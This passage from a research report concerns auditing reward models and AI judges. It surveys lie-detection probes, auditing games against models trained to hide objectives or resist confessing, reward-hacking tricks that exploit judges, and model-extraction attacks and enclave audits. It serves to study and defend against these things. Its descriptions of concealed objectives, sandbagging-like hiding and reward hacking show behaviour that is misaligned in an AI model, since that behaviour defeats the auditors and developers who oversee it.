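Auditors who see only verdicts should also fail with graders, because a huge number of different answers could receive the same "accept". A reward model's numerical score would give the auditor more information. The sizes of the gains are less likely to carry over, because these classifiers had five inputs and three hidden layers, and the simulated developer always returned real activations, though from the wrong input. A developer who fabricated activations might be harder to catch.

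### Lies

The third task is closest to auditing a judge because the targets were language models, specifically open versions of Mistral, Gemma, Llama and Qwen with 24 to 72 billion parameters. The model received a hidden instruction either to answer truthfully or to deceive, and a user then asked whether a statement was true. The probe received the question and the reply but not the instruction, and had to classify whether the reply was a lie.

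On average, adding the hidden layer closest to the output raised AUROC by 0.13, and each additional layer raised it by 0.01 or less. The table compares adding this layer with adding more data. "Outputs" means the reply and a summary of its token probabilities. The figures are averages over 64 runs with the largest probe.

| Target | Outputs, 100 transcripts | Outputs, 3,000 transcripts | One hidden layer, 100 transcripts | One hidden layer, 3,000 transcripts |
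|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral | 0.69 | 0.88 | 0.85 | 0.96 |
| Gemma | 0.79 | 0.93 | 0.93 | 0.98 |
| Llama | 0.73 | 0.92 | 0.94 | 0.98 |
| Qwen | 0.70 | 0.88 | 0.98 | 1.00 |

For Gemma, an auditor without access to a hidden layer needed about 30 times as many transcripts to match an auditor with access to one. For Mistral, it needed about 17 times as many (3,000 rather than 180). For Llama and Qwen, 100 transcripts with the layer beat 3,000 without it, so no amount of data in the experiment could replace the layer. More varied data might have done better, because by 3,000 transcripts each model's training set included every available statement, and the last additions were mostly further replies about the same statements.

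Computing power mattered much less. With 3,000 transcripts, a probe 25 times larger improved AUROC by at most 0.035, and logistic regression, which has no hidden layers, did about as well as the best neural network.

These exchange rates hold only for the kind of lie in the training data. Goyal and colleagues tested the same probes, without retraining, on three other kinds:

- A user states a harmful purpose, and the model denies knowing an answer that it does know.
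- A user states a harmful purpose, and the model picks a wrong option in a multiple-choice question.
- The model describes itself as the opposite of what it normally says it is.

With full access and all 3,000 transcripts, average AUROC fell from 0.99 on the familiar kind of lie to 0.67 on the new ones. On the multiple-choice lies, Llama's probe reached 0.57 with token probabilities but only 0.49 with all the hidden layers added. For probes that use hidden layers, going from 100 to 3,000 transcripts also lowered AUROC on new kinds of lie, by 0.015 to 0.028 on average.

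The drop may have occurred because the probes partly learned to detect traces of the instruction to deceive, which is absent when a model lies for another reason. The drop was smallest for Llama on the self-description lies, where the hidden instruction could also tell the model to lie. Similarly, an auditor who trains a probe on a judge told to favor flattery could end up detecting the instruction rather than the preference for flattery.

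The drop on unfamiliar cases should carry over to judges, because Campos and colleagues saw the same drop when they trained probes on judges of computer code. The benefit of the last hidden layer is less certain, because it varied between these four models, and Mukherjee and Sitaram got better readings from the middle layers of reward models than from the final score. With only the reply text, AUROC was 0.91 for Gemma but 0.78 for Mistral, so a rule that sets one level of access for all graders could be too strict for some and too lax for others.

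### A model with a hidden objective

In Goyal and colleagues' experiments, the probe is designed to detect something specified in advance. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks, Treutlein and colleagues instead set up a game in which four teams of people investigated a model without knowing its objective. The model had been trained to exploit supposed biases of reward models and to hide that it was doing so. The model in the hardest Diff Mining test is based on this one.

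Three of the four teams found it. Goyal and colleagues point out that one of these teams had the model's weights and training data, and that the team that failed could only query the model through an interface.

This result is often cited as evidence for white-box access, but the teams differed in access to both the weights and the training data, and either alone might have been enough. Only one team had the restricted access, and a more skilled team might have succeeded with it. The same people can't repeat the game because they would already know the answer.

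AI agents can play the auditing game repeatedly. In Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents*, an agent could chat with the model, search its training data by meaning, and use interpretability tools. The last two were both key to winning. In one example, the agent noticed signs in a model's internals that the model recommended bottled water too often, then confirmed this by asking the model questions.

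A single agent found the hidden objective in 13% of attempts under realistic conditions, often because it fixated on an early guess. When Anthropic ran many agents in parallel and combined their findings, the success rate rose to 42%. If the agents' failures were independent, five agents would have a 50% chance of at least one success (1 − 0.87⁵). The combined rate was lower, which suggests that the agents tended to fail in similar ways or that the combining step sometimes discarded the right answer. Anthropic also used this game while developing the agent, so success rates may be lower on other targets.

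Training data has also proved useful in a different setting. In *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* (Lamerton and Roger, 2026), black-box audits rarely uncovered a planted loyalty unless the auditor knew whom it favored, but screening the training data flagged poisoned examples.

The game gives auditors of graders a reason to ask for preference data along with the weights. A reward model's training data consists largely of choices between answers, so auditors could search it for possible biases to test with matched pairs. How often this would work is unknown, because the game's model had a single planted objective that ran through its training data.

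### Fifty-six targets and thirteen sets of tools

Testing a tool on one model can't show whether it is useful in general. Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) therefore built 56 targets from Llama 3.3 70B for *AuditBench*. Each has one of 14 hidden behaviors, such as flattering users, inventing citations or writing code that only passes the tests. Half the targets learned their behavior from documents describing it and half from example conversations. All of them then received either weaker or stronger training against confessing.

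The auditor was an agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5. It investigated each target 16 times with each set of tools, and ended each investigation with ten guesses. An investigation succeeded if any guess was right. Some of the results were:

| Tools in addition to ordinary chat | Success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Continuing raw text, with a helper model writing the prompts | 58.0% |
| Writing the user's next message, with a helper model | 53.2% |
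| Completing a reply that the auditor has begun, with a helper model | 51.6% |
| The same three tools without a helper model | 34.5–35.0% |
| Steering the target toward honesty | 22.3% |

The three best tools need only the target's text output, though an ordinary chat window doesn't offer them. Without the usual chat format, a model may reveal things it has learned to hide when it answers as an assistant. For example, one target gave only positive feedback to researchers from Anthropic. When the auditor had it write the user's side of a conversation, it produced users who said they worked at Anthropic, so the auditor knew what to test. With the weaker training against confessions, the auditor found this behavior in 15 of 16 attempts on one version of the target and 14 of 16 on the other, and none of the white-box tools helped.

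White-box tools helped with some targets. On targets that had learned from documents and had the weaker training against confessions, the success rate averaged 46.9% across five white-box tools, compared with 40.2% for chat alone. The tools made almost no difference on targets that had learned from conversations and had the same weaker training. On targets with the stronger training, they lowered the success rate by 3.5 to 3.8 percentage points. The gain on targets that had learned from documents may explain why interpretability did so well in the hidden-objective game, whose model had also learned from documents.

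The comparison isn't entirely fair to white-box tools. For the three best black-box tools, a helper model wrote varied prompts and the auditor could give it hints, while most white-box tools read activations from the same 50 generic prompts. The helper gives the auditor more queries and computing power, so part of the black-box lead may come from those resources. Sheshadri and colleagues didn't test a sparse autoencoder on prompts a helper wrote for it.

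They also found that a tool can produce good evidence without improving the audit, for several reasons:

- **The agent may not use it.** In two-thirds of the investigations that offered raw text completion without a helper, the agent never tried it.
- **The tool may mislead.** Targets steered toward honesty often confessed to faults they didn't have, and the agent spent its effort on those.
- **The agent may not see what the evidence means.** For a target that cheated on programming tests, a sparse autoencoder brought up features about the format of competitive programming problems. The agent responded with generic coding questions and missed the cheating.

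These failures concern the auditor, so they should also occur in audits of graders. A developer could grant full access to activations without improving the audit if the auditor had no time to turn the raw readings into a usable tool. Sheshadri and colleagues needed several rounds of filtering to make their tool usable.

The ranking of tools is less likely to carry over to graders. The best tools get a model to write revealing text, which might work on a judge but can't work on a reward model that returns only a number. Graders also aren't normally trained to conceal their faults.

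### When internal tools help and when they hurt

In *How to Train Your Model Organism*, Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026) compared auditors on more ordinary faults. (A model organism is a model in which researchers plant a known fault to study it.) They trained versions of Llama-3.1-8B to answer medical questions with one of three biases: toward diagnosing rheumatoid arthritis in women, toward aggressive treatment for young patients, or toward low doses for Asian patients. In 163 versions, the bias took hold well enough to audit.

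The auditor, an AI agent, started with ten of the model's answers. It could then write its own medical cases, read the model's reasoning and, in some conditions, use one of three white-box tools: steering toward honesty, a sparse autoencoder, or a "Jacobian lens", which shows the words that an activation makes the model more likely to produce. Another model graded the auditor's description of the bias from 1 to 5. The auditor audited each version three times per condition.

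Black-box audits did best on race and worst on age, in the same order as the models' tendency to state the bias in their reasoning:

| Planted bias | Share of biased answers whose reasoning used the bias openly |
|---|---|
| Race | 79% |
| Gender | 44% |
| Age | 9% |

Across all the versions, this share had a rank correlation of 0.79 with the black-box auditor's grade. Much of that correlation may come from differences between the three biases, which could also differ in how easy they are to guess. Still, an auditor who can read "as the patient is from Asia" in the reasoning behind a low dose hardly needs activations, which is a simple explanation for the correlation.

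All three white-box tools helped on race, the bias that models stated most often in their reasoning. On age, the bias they stated least often, steering lowered the average grade by 0.21. One might expect the reverse, with white-box tools helping most when the model's reasoning doesn't mention the bias.

White-box tools helped the auditor in one case and misled it in another. For one model with the race bias, the Jacobian lens showed "Asians" and "ethnicity" alongside "dosage", "minimal" and "smaller". The auditor with the lens correctly identified the bias as underdosing, while the black-box auditor gave only a vague description of unsound practice. The average grade rose from 3.44 to 4.44. For one model with the age bias, steering caused the model to mention lithium in a case about a different drug. The auditor suspected a habit of prescribing lithium for bipolar disorder, spent all of one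 investigation on that idea, and did not test age in any of the three. The grade fell from 3.11 to 1.00.

In the black-box audits, the auditor could take up to 15 turns but used an average of 3.4, so a more persistent auditor might have found more without any internal tools.

The results also depended on how the researchers planted the bias. For models with the race bias, the Jacobian lens gave more revealing readings when the model had kept more of its medical knowledge. Its readings were less revealing for gender-biased models that remained better at ordinary conversation. A tool that finds planted faults may therefore do better or worse on faults that arise in a grader's normal training. Wang and colleagues caution that these relationships are correlations, and that exam questions are simpler than real medical decisions.

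The link between stated reasoning and successful audits is most relevant to graders that explain their marks. If a judge's explanations mention an answer's length or author, the auditor should start there. A reward model gives no explanations, so the auditor would have to guess which attribute affects the score and test the guess with matched pairs. Someone auditing the age bias could have done this by changing only the patient's age.

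## What each kind of access could leak

The access an auditor needs to find a grader's faults also lets a careless or hostile auditor leak or steal information. Verdicts alone can be enough to train a useful copy of the grader, so the risk doesn't rise steadily with each tier of access.

### Scores: a copy, or free use

An auditor who knows the toy grader's three features and sees numerical scores can copy it with four queries. A wrong, plain answer scores 0, and adding each feature to it separately gives scores of 2, 0.8 and 6. Real graders have no short formula like this, so someone copying one trains another model to predict its outputs, which is called distillation.

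Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, trained smaller judges on the verdicts of their own 32-billion-parameter judge, which had compared 21,827 pairs of short stories. An untrained 4-billion-parameter model agreed with the large judge on 60.0% of test pairs, and the best trained version agreed on 83.2%. *Shrinking the Generation-Verification Gap with Weak Verifiers* (2025) reports a 400-million-parameter copy, trained on the combined scores of a group of verifiers, that kept 98.2% of the group's performance.

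A copy that agrees with the original grader may still be a poor substitute for it in training. The copies that reasoned before giving a verdict agreed with the large judge more often than those that answered at once, yet in seven of eight matched comparisons the large judge gave higher ratings to the policies trained with the quick copies. According to the survey *From Models to Services* (2026), copies of whole chatbots mostly pick up style and rarely pick up knowledge or ability. A grader does a narrower job than a chatbot, which may make it easier to copy.

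A hostile auditor can also train a policy directly on the grader's scores, without first copying the grader. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) alleges that the Chinese developer DeepSeek used Claude as a reward model in this way, sending it answers to grade against rubrics. The grading was part of a campaign of more than 150,000 exchanges that also covered other tasks.

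Capping queries doesn't solve the problem, because an audit can need more queries than training a model does. Finding the toy grader's rare phrase by blind sampling takes about 300,000 answers, nearly 14 times the number of verdicts used to train the story judges and almost four times what Lyu and colleagues used to train a policy. Adding noise to the scores makes them less useful for training, as Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) found for classifiers in *Caliber*, but it also makes an honest auditor's matched-pair comparisons less precise.

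Someone with a copy of a grader can use gradients to search the copy for exploits, then try them on the original. *Leveraging Extracted Model Adversaries for Improved Black Box Attacks* (2020) describes this method for question-answering systems. An honest auditor who has been refused access to gradients could also use it.

### Logits: the last layer

A language model computes its logits by multiplying its last hidden state, a list of h numbers, by a matrix with one row per token. Because the vocabulary is much larger than h, the logits leak information about the matrix. If h were 2, every list of logits would be a mixture of any two independent lists. An outsider can therefore find h by collecting lists of logits until each new one is a mixture of the earlier ones. The same calculation recovers the matrix, up to an unknown mixing of its columns.

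*Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (Carlini, Paleka and colleagues, 2024) used this on OpenAI's commercial models. The interface showed probabilities for only the five most likely tokens but let users add a bias to the logits of tokens they chose. The researchers used the bias to push four tokens at a time into the top five, compared each with a fixed reference token, and repeated this across the vocabulary.

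| OpenAI model | Cost of finding h | Cost of recovering the matrix |
|---|---|---|
| ada | $1 | $4 |
| babbage | $2 | $12 |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct | $200 | $2,000 (estimate) |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-1106 | $800 | $8,000 (estimate) |

OpenAI had given permission and confirmed that the sizes were right. OpenAI and Google then changed their interfaces to make the attack harder or more expensive. The team saw no obvious way to extend the attack past the last layer, and no immediate practical use for that layer.

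Later work has shown that hiding the probabilities is not enough. Carlini and colleagues had suggested replacing biases with a list of banned tokens, but a user can still recover the whole ranking by repeatedly banning the top token and seeing which one comes next. Finlayson, Grivas and colleagues (2026) found in *Token Rankings are Unforgeable Language Model Signatures* that rankings alone are enough to approximate the last layer of a 70-million-parameter model. Showing only a short list of top tokens prevents this.

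Chen and Gong (2026), in *Logit Leakage through Floating-Point Bias Addition*, recovered logits using only the identity of the chosen token, provided that users can set biases. Computers round numbers more coarsely as the numbers get larger, so the exact bias that switches the choice from one token to another depends slightly on the size of the original logits. Under their assumptions about the arithmetic, at most 52 queries recover two logits exactly, whereas earlier methods recovered only the differences between logits. They also extracted the output layer of a small model. In their tests, subtracting the largest logit before adding the biases stopped the new leak.

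These attacks threaten judges but not standard reward models. Even for a judge, the 2024 method needs logits for more than h tokens. A developer could return only the gap between "yes" and "no", which is all that many tests of a judge require. That would not be enough for Diff Mining, which needs values for the whole vocabulary. Full probabilities may also expose more than one layer. *Identified-Set Geometry of Distributional Model Extraction under Top-K Censored API Access* (2026) cites a proof that they allow efficient copying of models whose logits have a simple enough structure.

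### Activations, gradients and weights

The toy grader's gradient, (2, 0.8, 6), is its entire formula, and an auditor can get it from one answer. In a reward model with a linear readout, the gradient of the score with respect to the last hidden state is the readout W. A single query therefore reveals W, while an auditor with only activations and scores would need a few thousand.

The earlier layers are much harder to copy. Carlini and colleagues recount that Milli and others copied a two-layer network almost perfectly from its gradients in 2019. Later attacks did not need gradients, and *End-to-End Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Model Extraction Using Efficient Sign Recovery* (2026) uses only labels. But these networks are small and simple. *Extraction meets Distillation* (2026) also studied small networks, and some stages of its reconstruction used gradients, activations and even some of the true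 weights. Such methods have not been extended to large language models because of their attention layers, token inputs and size. For a large grader, distillation is the more realistic threat. Each answer would give the copier thousands of activations to imitate instead of one score. This should speed up the copying, but these experiments did not test it on a grader.

Someone who takes the weights can train policies against the grader, retrain it, or search it for exploits, and the developer cannot count their queries or withdraw their access.

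Interventions can leak the grader in less obvious ways. If an auditor may set the last layer's activations, they can put a 1 in one position and 0 everywhere else, and the score will be the corresponding weight in W, plus any constant the grader adds. A trial policy is also a partial copy of the grader that trained it, so an auditor who keeps the policy also keeps much of the information about the grader's preferences. If training came close to its optimum, the implicit-reward formula can recover the grader's ranking of answers from the policy's probabilities.

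### Bulk secrets and brief secrets

Apollo Research distinguishes "diffuse" secrets, which are valuable only in bulk, from "concentrated" ones, which fit in a few sentences. Training data and model weights are diffuse. If the auditor works on the developer's machines and the developer limits outgoing data, taking a useful amount of either becomes impractical. For example, a 72-billion-parameter reward model stored at two bytes per parameter fills 144 gigabytes, which would take 144 days to remove at one gigabyte a day.

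Verdicts are an exception because no practical limit on outgoing data would stop an auditor from taking them. Each is a single bit, so the 21,827 verdicts that trained the story judges would fit in less than three kilobytes. An auditor who already has the stories needs only the verdicts.

Some secrets about a grader are short enough to remember, such as its base model, its rubric, the group size used in training, or the fact that a certain phrase earns 6 points. Even a single number can be sensitive. Carlini's team published h for OpenAI's older models but withheld it for the GPT-3.5 models at the company's request. Network controls can't stop an auditor from repeating a fact they remember, so the developer has to rely on trust and a confidentiality agreement.

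A leak could do more harm when one auditor works for several rivals. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) says that its staff had access to internal models and nonpublic information from Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI for a single study. METR's *How we protect confidential information* (2026) describes its precautions. Staff refer to each unreleased model by an animal codename, and only the researchers evaluating it can see its outputs. New employees practice answering awkward questions, and METR keeps a log of slips. It also warns staff not to confirm that they lack access to something, because a series of such denials can reveal by elimination what they do have access to.

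### Personal data in preference records

Preference records can contain personal data about both users and labelers. Users' prompts may include names, medical details or private letters, and labelers' choices may reveal their opinions. An auditor tracing a bias to particular labelers needs to know which labels came from the same person, but not who that person is. The developer can therefore replace labelers' names with codes, but this doesn't remove personal details from the prompts.

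Some of this text could leak even if the developer never shares the records, because language models sometimes repeat their training data. *Beyond Indistinguishability* (2026) measures the risk that someone with only query access could extract protected passages, but it did not study graders. A judge fine-tuned on preference records could presumably repeat them in its explanations, while a reward model that returns only a number can't reveal their text this way.

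### Publishing a grader's weaknesses

Developers train language models on internet text, including AI research. If an auditor publishes that a judge accepts a lone "{", the finding may end up in the pretraining data of a policy later trained against a judge.

Lyu and colleagues' exposure formula, which counts both how often the policy uses a trick and how often the judge accepts it, shows why this could matter. Their judges were protected because the original policy rarely used the tricks. Even if a judge had accepted every trick, that policy's exposure would have been below 0.03 rewarded answers per step, about 70 times lower than that of any trick that took hold first. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) suggests that rarity also explains why policies exploited some biases planted in a judge but not others.

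The evidence that text can remove this protection varies in strength. When Lyu and colleagues planted two tricks in 3% to 3.8% of the fine-tuning examples, the policy exploited one of the tricks in all six runs. But the examples contained the tricks themselves, not articles about them, and in the main runs the link between a larger dose of these examples and exploitation fell just short of statistical significance (p = 0.056).

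Other experiments used descriptions. In *Training on Documents About Reward Hacking Induces Reward Hacking*, Hu, Wright and colleagues found that training on documents that discussed a model's tendency to cheat, without demonstrating it, could make models cheat more or less. They call the work preliminary. In a larger Anthropic experiment, summarized in *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*, invented documents describing exploits made up 1% of a training mix. The model then trained in real coding environments that were open to those exploits, and learned to cheat in them. The hidden-objective game and the o3 belief experiment also used invented documents to change what models did about their graders.

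In all these cases researchers deliberately supplied large amounts of text. The most direct evidence about ordinary publications is a remark by the Anthropic researchers, quoted in *Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning Systems* (2025), that earlier alignment papers seemed to influence their model's behavior in some tests. Those papers were not about faults in graders. In *Shallow Beliefs* (2026), even about 56,000 documents presenting reward hacking as compatible with good behavior did not stop a model that learned to hack from becoming misaligned in other ways. There is good evidence that concentrated training text can change how a policy treats its grader, but it is much less certain that one audit report would.

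The forum post *Consider keeping your threat models private* takes Hu and colleagues' result as a reason for secrecy. But there are good reasons to publish. Casper and colleagues argue that people need to know the auditors' access and methods to interpret an audit properly. Secrecy also may not last. Another team independently found the flaw in OpenAI's interface at about the same time as Carlini and colleagues, who argue that attackers would probably have found it too.

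Publication helps most when many developers share a fault. *Maco-RL* (2026) reports that models working on the SWE-bench Verified programming tasks looked up the correct fixes in the projects' version history. Other developers who use those tasks can now check for the same leak. Lyu and colleagues published how often seven open judges accept each of 14 tricks, so anyone using one of those judges knows which tricks to block.

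The exposure formula also helps show when publishing is worth the risk. Suppose a judge accepts a trick 90% of the time, and reading about it leads a policy to use it in 1% of answers. With 256 answers per step, the exposure is 2.3, slightly above the lowest level at which any trick took hold in the main runs. If the developer responds to the report by cutting the acceptance rate to 0.5%, exposure falls to about 0.01. An auditor should therefore tell the affected developers first, as Carlini and colleagues did, and publish the exact trick after they have had time to fix it. If the fault can't be fixed quickly, the auditor could publish the method and the error rate but withhold the trick's exact wording.

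### The auditor's own security

A developer that shares a grader also depends on the auditor's security. METR (2026) disclosed two security incidents from that year and believes the attackers obtained no sensitive information in either.

In March, a researcher without access to sensitive data was running AI agents on a personal cloud server. A flaw in an app written with AI silently turned off the app's login check, leaving it open to the internet for several days. An attacker asked an agent for its access key to a developer's public models and used about $600,000 worth of credits over three weeks. METR was slow to notice because its evaluations use a lot of computing, the developer had donated the credits, and the key had no spending limit. Weeks earlier, METR had published a description of its security controls, which included approved devices and central logins, but those controls didn't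 cover the researcher's server.

A bug in METR's public transcript viewer could have given outsiders access to unpublished evaluation data. The viewer's database was meant to hold only data from non-sensitive models, but someone had accidentally included some from sensitive ones. In May, while the bug was present, attackers who seemed to want money, and possibly access to advanced models, began probing METR's public systems. They tried the viewer in passing but apparently missed the bug. METR took the viewer offline when it learned of the campaign, then restored it a few days later with the bug still there. An independent security researcher eventually reported it.

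## Running audits without handing over the grader

A developer can avoid many of these leaks by letting the auditor use a grader without giving the auditor a copy. Shevlane (2022), in *Structured access*, describes this approach for AI systems in general. The developer keeps the model on its own servers, decides what outsiders may do with it, and can withdraw access at any time. Ordinary commercial interfaces already work this way but usually offer little beyond scores. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024), drawing partly on 2023 work by Bucknall and Trager, found that the interfaces then available lacked the depth and flexibility that much research and auditing requires. Developers now have several technical ways to offer the deeper tiers of access while keeping similar control over the model.

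### Experiments on a remote model

The National Deep Inference Fabric (NDIF) is a research service that lets outsiders read and alter the activations of models running on its servers. Fiotto-Kaufman, Loftus and colleagues (2024), in *NNsight and NDIF*, explain how an experiment works:

1. The researcher writes ordinary Python code that says which internal values to read or change.
2. A software library called NNsight converts the code into an "intervention graph", a list of operations and the points in the model where each one applies.
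3. The server runs the model and carries out the operations at those points.
4. The server sends back only the values that the researcher marked for saving.

In one example, the researcher sets three numbers inside Llama-3.1-8B to 10 while it processes "The truth is the", and the model continues with "lie" instead of "truth". The same method handles gradients, weight changes and training loops, so a service like this could in principle support every tier up to interventions.

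An older service called Petals sends activations to the researcher, who alters them and sends them back. NDIF alters them on the server and can return just the final measurement. Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues chose this design for speed, but it would also suit a developer with secrets, because fewer internal values are sent to the researcher. The developer could also read an intervention graph before running it.

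NDIF hosts only models whose weights are already public, so it has never had to keep weights secret. Users work on a copy of the parameters, which stops one user's experiment from affecting another's but doesn't hide them. A developer that offered a private reward model this way would need to restrict what users can save, since a single gradient at the last layer reveals the whole readout.

A remote service also requires the auditor to trust the developer. The developer could run a cleaner grader than the one the auditor asked for, or keep the auditor's test answers and train on them.

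### An enclave audit from start to finish

Secure enclaves are meant to protect both sides. The manufacturer builds secret numbers into each processor, which uses them to sign statements about the software it is running. Anyone can check the signature against certificates the manufacturer publishes. The processor also encrypts the enclave's memory with a temporary key, so the machine's operator sees only scrambled data.

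Suppose an auditor wants to test a private reward model for flattery, using 400 private pairs of answers. The steps below combine the procedures in *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) and *Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025). Both papers are about language models, but an auditor could apply the same steps to a reward model.

1. The developer supplies a mock grader with the same interface and meaningless weights. The auditor uses it to write and debug the test code.
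2. One side starts an enclave on a rented cloud computer. It can switch the enclave off but can't see inside.
3. As each layer of software loads, the enclave computes its hash, a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters a single character. It also creates a fresh encryption key. The processor signs a report containing the hashes and the public half of the key. This report is the attestation.
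4. Each side checks the signature and compares the hashes with those of the software it expects. If the software is open source and always builds identically, either side can rebuild it and compute the hashes itself. Each side also supplies a random number that must appear in the report, so nobody can pass off an old one.
5. The developer encrypts the weights, and the auditor encrypts the answers, so that only this enclave can decrypt them.
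6. Both sides approve the code that will run.
7. The enclave scores all 800 answers and releases only the average difference and its 95% interval. It then shuts down and erases everything else.

The enclave can also sign the result in a form that other people can check later:

signed statement = sign(hash of grader, hash of test code, hash of answers, result)

If the result is 0.8, the auditor knows which grader produced it without seeing the grader's weights. The developer would also find it harder to substitute the response to a different input, because that would require changing the code, which would change the hash.

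Step 6 is awkward when the code is secret. Trask, Messing and colleagues propose letting each side black out parts of its code, as long as the hidden lines call only functions on an agreed list, none of which can send data out. This works because a model's code consists mostly of calls to public functions for adding and multiplying. The auditor can be fairly confident that the hidden lines won't leak the test answers, but still doesn't know what those lines compute. They could, for example, lower the score of anything that looks like a test for flattery.

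### The pilots so far

OpenMined, a nonprofit that builds software for such audits, ran a first trial in 2024 with Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute (then the AI Safety Institute). Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues report in *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation* that they used stand-ins for the secrets: GPT-2, a small public language model, and five rows of a biology dataset. The process took 28 minutes and 3 seconds with everyone on the same call. The participants spent all but 1 minute and 11 seconds preparing and approving the computation; the remaining time went to moving the data and running the test.

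OpenMined acknowledges in *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model* that the 2024 trial missed its main goal of protecting real secrets. In *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations*, Isaac, Messing and Lum (2026) announced in August two newer pilots that did protect real secrets. Both tested Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, running on a single NVIDIA H100 processor. In one, the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI) used safety prompts that no model had ever processed, from a reserve kept by the benchmark organization MLCommons. In the other, Singapore's AI Safety Institute used its own prompts, designed to draw out content that would be harmful in Singapore. Neither evaluator could see the model's weights, and Google could not see the prompts or the responses.

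In their technical report, Trask, Messing and colleagues describe what the pilots left out. AVERI could not inspect all of Gemini's code because rewriting it to use only public functions would have taken too much engineering. AVERI accepted the arrangement anyway. Outsiders also can't rebuild the enclave's operating system to check its hash, and Google's own services signed and verified the attestation.

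An enclave protects its users as long as the cloud provider and the chip manufacturer don't collude against them. Here the cloud provider was also the developer under test, which weakens the guarantee considerably. The pilots are good evidence that a large developer and an outside evaluator can agree on such an audit and carry it out, but much weaker evidence that a developer determined to cheat would fail.

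All of these pilots tested a model's outputs. For activations, the best evidence comes from Pour Demain, a think tank in Brussels. *Auditing a frontier model without seeing its weights* (McCann-Sayles and Verma, 2026) describes how Pour Demain read activations from GLM-5.1 inside an enclave, using *vLLM-Lens*, a tool for running probes and steering on large models. GLM-5.1 is an open-weight language model with about 744 billion parameters, and it was spread over eight processors. It is probably larger than most graders, so size alone should not prevent an activation audit of a reward model or judge.

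### What an enclave costs

Early enclaves ran only on CPUs, which are slow at running language models. Schnabl and colleagues put Llama-3.1-8B in one, compressed to four bits per weight to fit, and gave it 500 prompts from each of three benchmarks.

| | Enclave, compressed model | Ordinary GPU, full model |
|---|---|---|
| Speed (tokens per second) | 1.84 | 202 |
| Cost per 100,000 tokens | $5.80 | $0.12 |
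| Accuracy on MMLU, a knowledge exam | 51.4% | 58.9% |

Suppose an auditor wants a judge to mark 300,000 answers, the number needed to find the toy grader's rare phrase by blind sampling, and the judge writes 100 tokens about each. At these rates, the job would take the enclave about 189 days and cost $1,740, while the GPU would finish in under two days for $36. Compression also means the auditor is testing the compressed model instead of the full one. Schnabl and colleagues' system can prove that the compressed model came from the full one, but not that the two behave alike, and their verdicts on close cases might well differ.

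Newer GPUs have enclave protection built in. Both pilot reports quote NVIDIA's claim that it slows computation by less than 5%, but the actual slowdown depends heavily on the task. Verma and Drean (2026), in *How does NVIDIA Confidential Computing impact inference and training performance?*, measured the slowdown on recent hardware for Tinfoil, a company that sells enclave computing. The activation figures in the table come from the GLM-5.1 test.

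| Work inside the enclave | Slowdown |
|---|---|
| Generating text with software adapted to enclaves | as little as 1% |
| Generating text with ordinary software, many requests at once | about 30% |
| Generating text with ordinary software, few requests at once | over 100% |
| Generating text while reading activations | 33–38% |
| Retraining all of a model's weights | 18–21% |
| Retraining a small set of added weights | 30–32% |

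Phala, another company in the business, measured losses of 13% to 22% for text generation on one of the same processors.

Calculations inside the GPU run at full speed. The delay comes from encrypting every instruction and piece of data that passes between the GPU and the main processor. Normally the GPU records the hundreds of instructions needed for each token and replays them on a single command. The tool that reads activations can't work with a recording, so the main processor has to send the instructions one by one, which is slow even without an enclave. In one set of timings, a task that normally took 0.45 seconds took 1.57 with the tool and 2.17 with both the tool and the enclave.

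A reward model reads an answer in one pass and writes nothing, so it should slow down less than a judge that writes out its reasons, though these tests didn't include a reward model. A slowdown of a third is acceptable for most audits. Agreeing on what to run may well take more effort than running it, as it did in the 2024 pilot.

### Cryptographic proofs

A zero-knowledge proof can confirm a test result without anyone having to trust a chip. For the flattery test, the developer would first publish a commitment to the grader's weights, which works like a sealed envelope: it fixes the weights without revealing them. The developer would then run the test and produce a proof of the following claim:

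there are weights W that match the commitment, and the agreed test, run with W on the agreed answers, gives 0.8

Anyone can check the proof. For the toy grader, the auditor would learn the weight on flattery but nothing about the 6 for the rare phrase.

The main obstacle is speed. According to Schnabl and colleagues, proving what a model computed is orders of magnitude slower than their enclave approach. If it were 1,000 times slower, a one-hour test would take about six weeks. Charnock and colleagues also think such tools will probably need to handle large computations more efficiently before developers can rely on them at scale.

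The developer also has to run the test to produce the proof, so in this basic form it sees the auditor's answers. That doesn't matter for a public benchmark, but it would spoil a secret set of matched pairs that the auditor hoped to reuse.

Proofs work well for tests that both sides can fully specify in advance, such as accuracy on a fixed set of answers or the average effect of adding a compliment. They are a poor fit for exploration, because an auditor who wants to follow up on something odd needs a new program and a new proof each time. *Auditor in a box* raises the same objection to secure multi-party computation, a related technique in which several parties compute a joint result without revealing their data to each other. The parties have to specify every computation formally, and the technique also takes a lot of computing power.

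### Deciding what may leave

An enclave keeps secrets only if its output doesn't contain them. Even averages need care. Suppose the auditor asks for the average effect of flattery over 400 pairs, and later for the average over the same pairs with one left out. Then

400 × (first average) − 399 × (second average) = the effect in the missing pair

Either request would look harmless to a reviewer, so the developer has to keep track of what it has already released.

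Activations are much harder to filter, partly because there are so many of them. A reward model with 80 layers and 8,192 numbers per token in each layer produces about 131 million numbers for a 200-token answer, or 262 megabytes at two bytes each. A limit of one gigabyte a day would make stealing a large grader's weights impractical, but it would also restrict an honest auditor to the activations for fewer than four such answers a day.

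The content is no easier to check than the volume. Activations and weights are both long lists of numbers, so a filter might not detect it if a hostile auditor's code copied weights into a file labeled as activations. Even real activations can reveal a reward model's readout when combined with enough scores.

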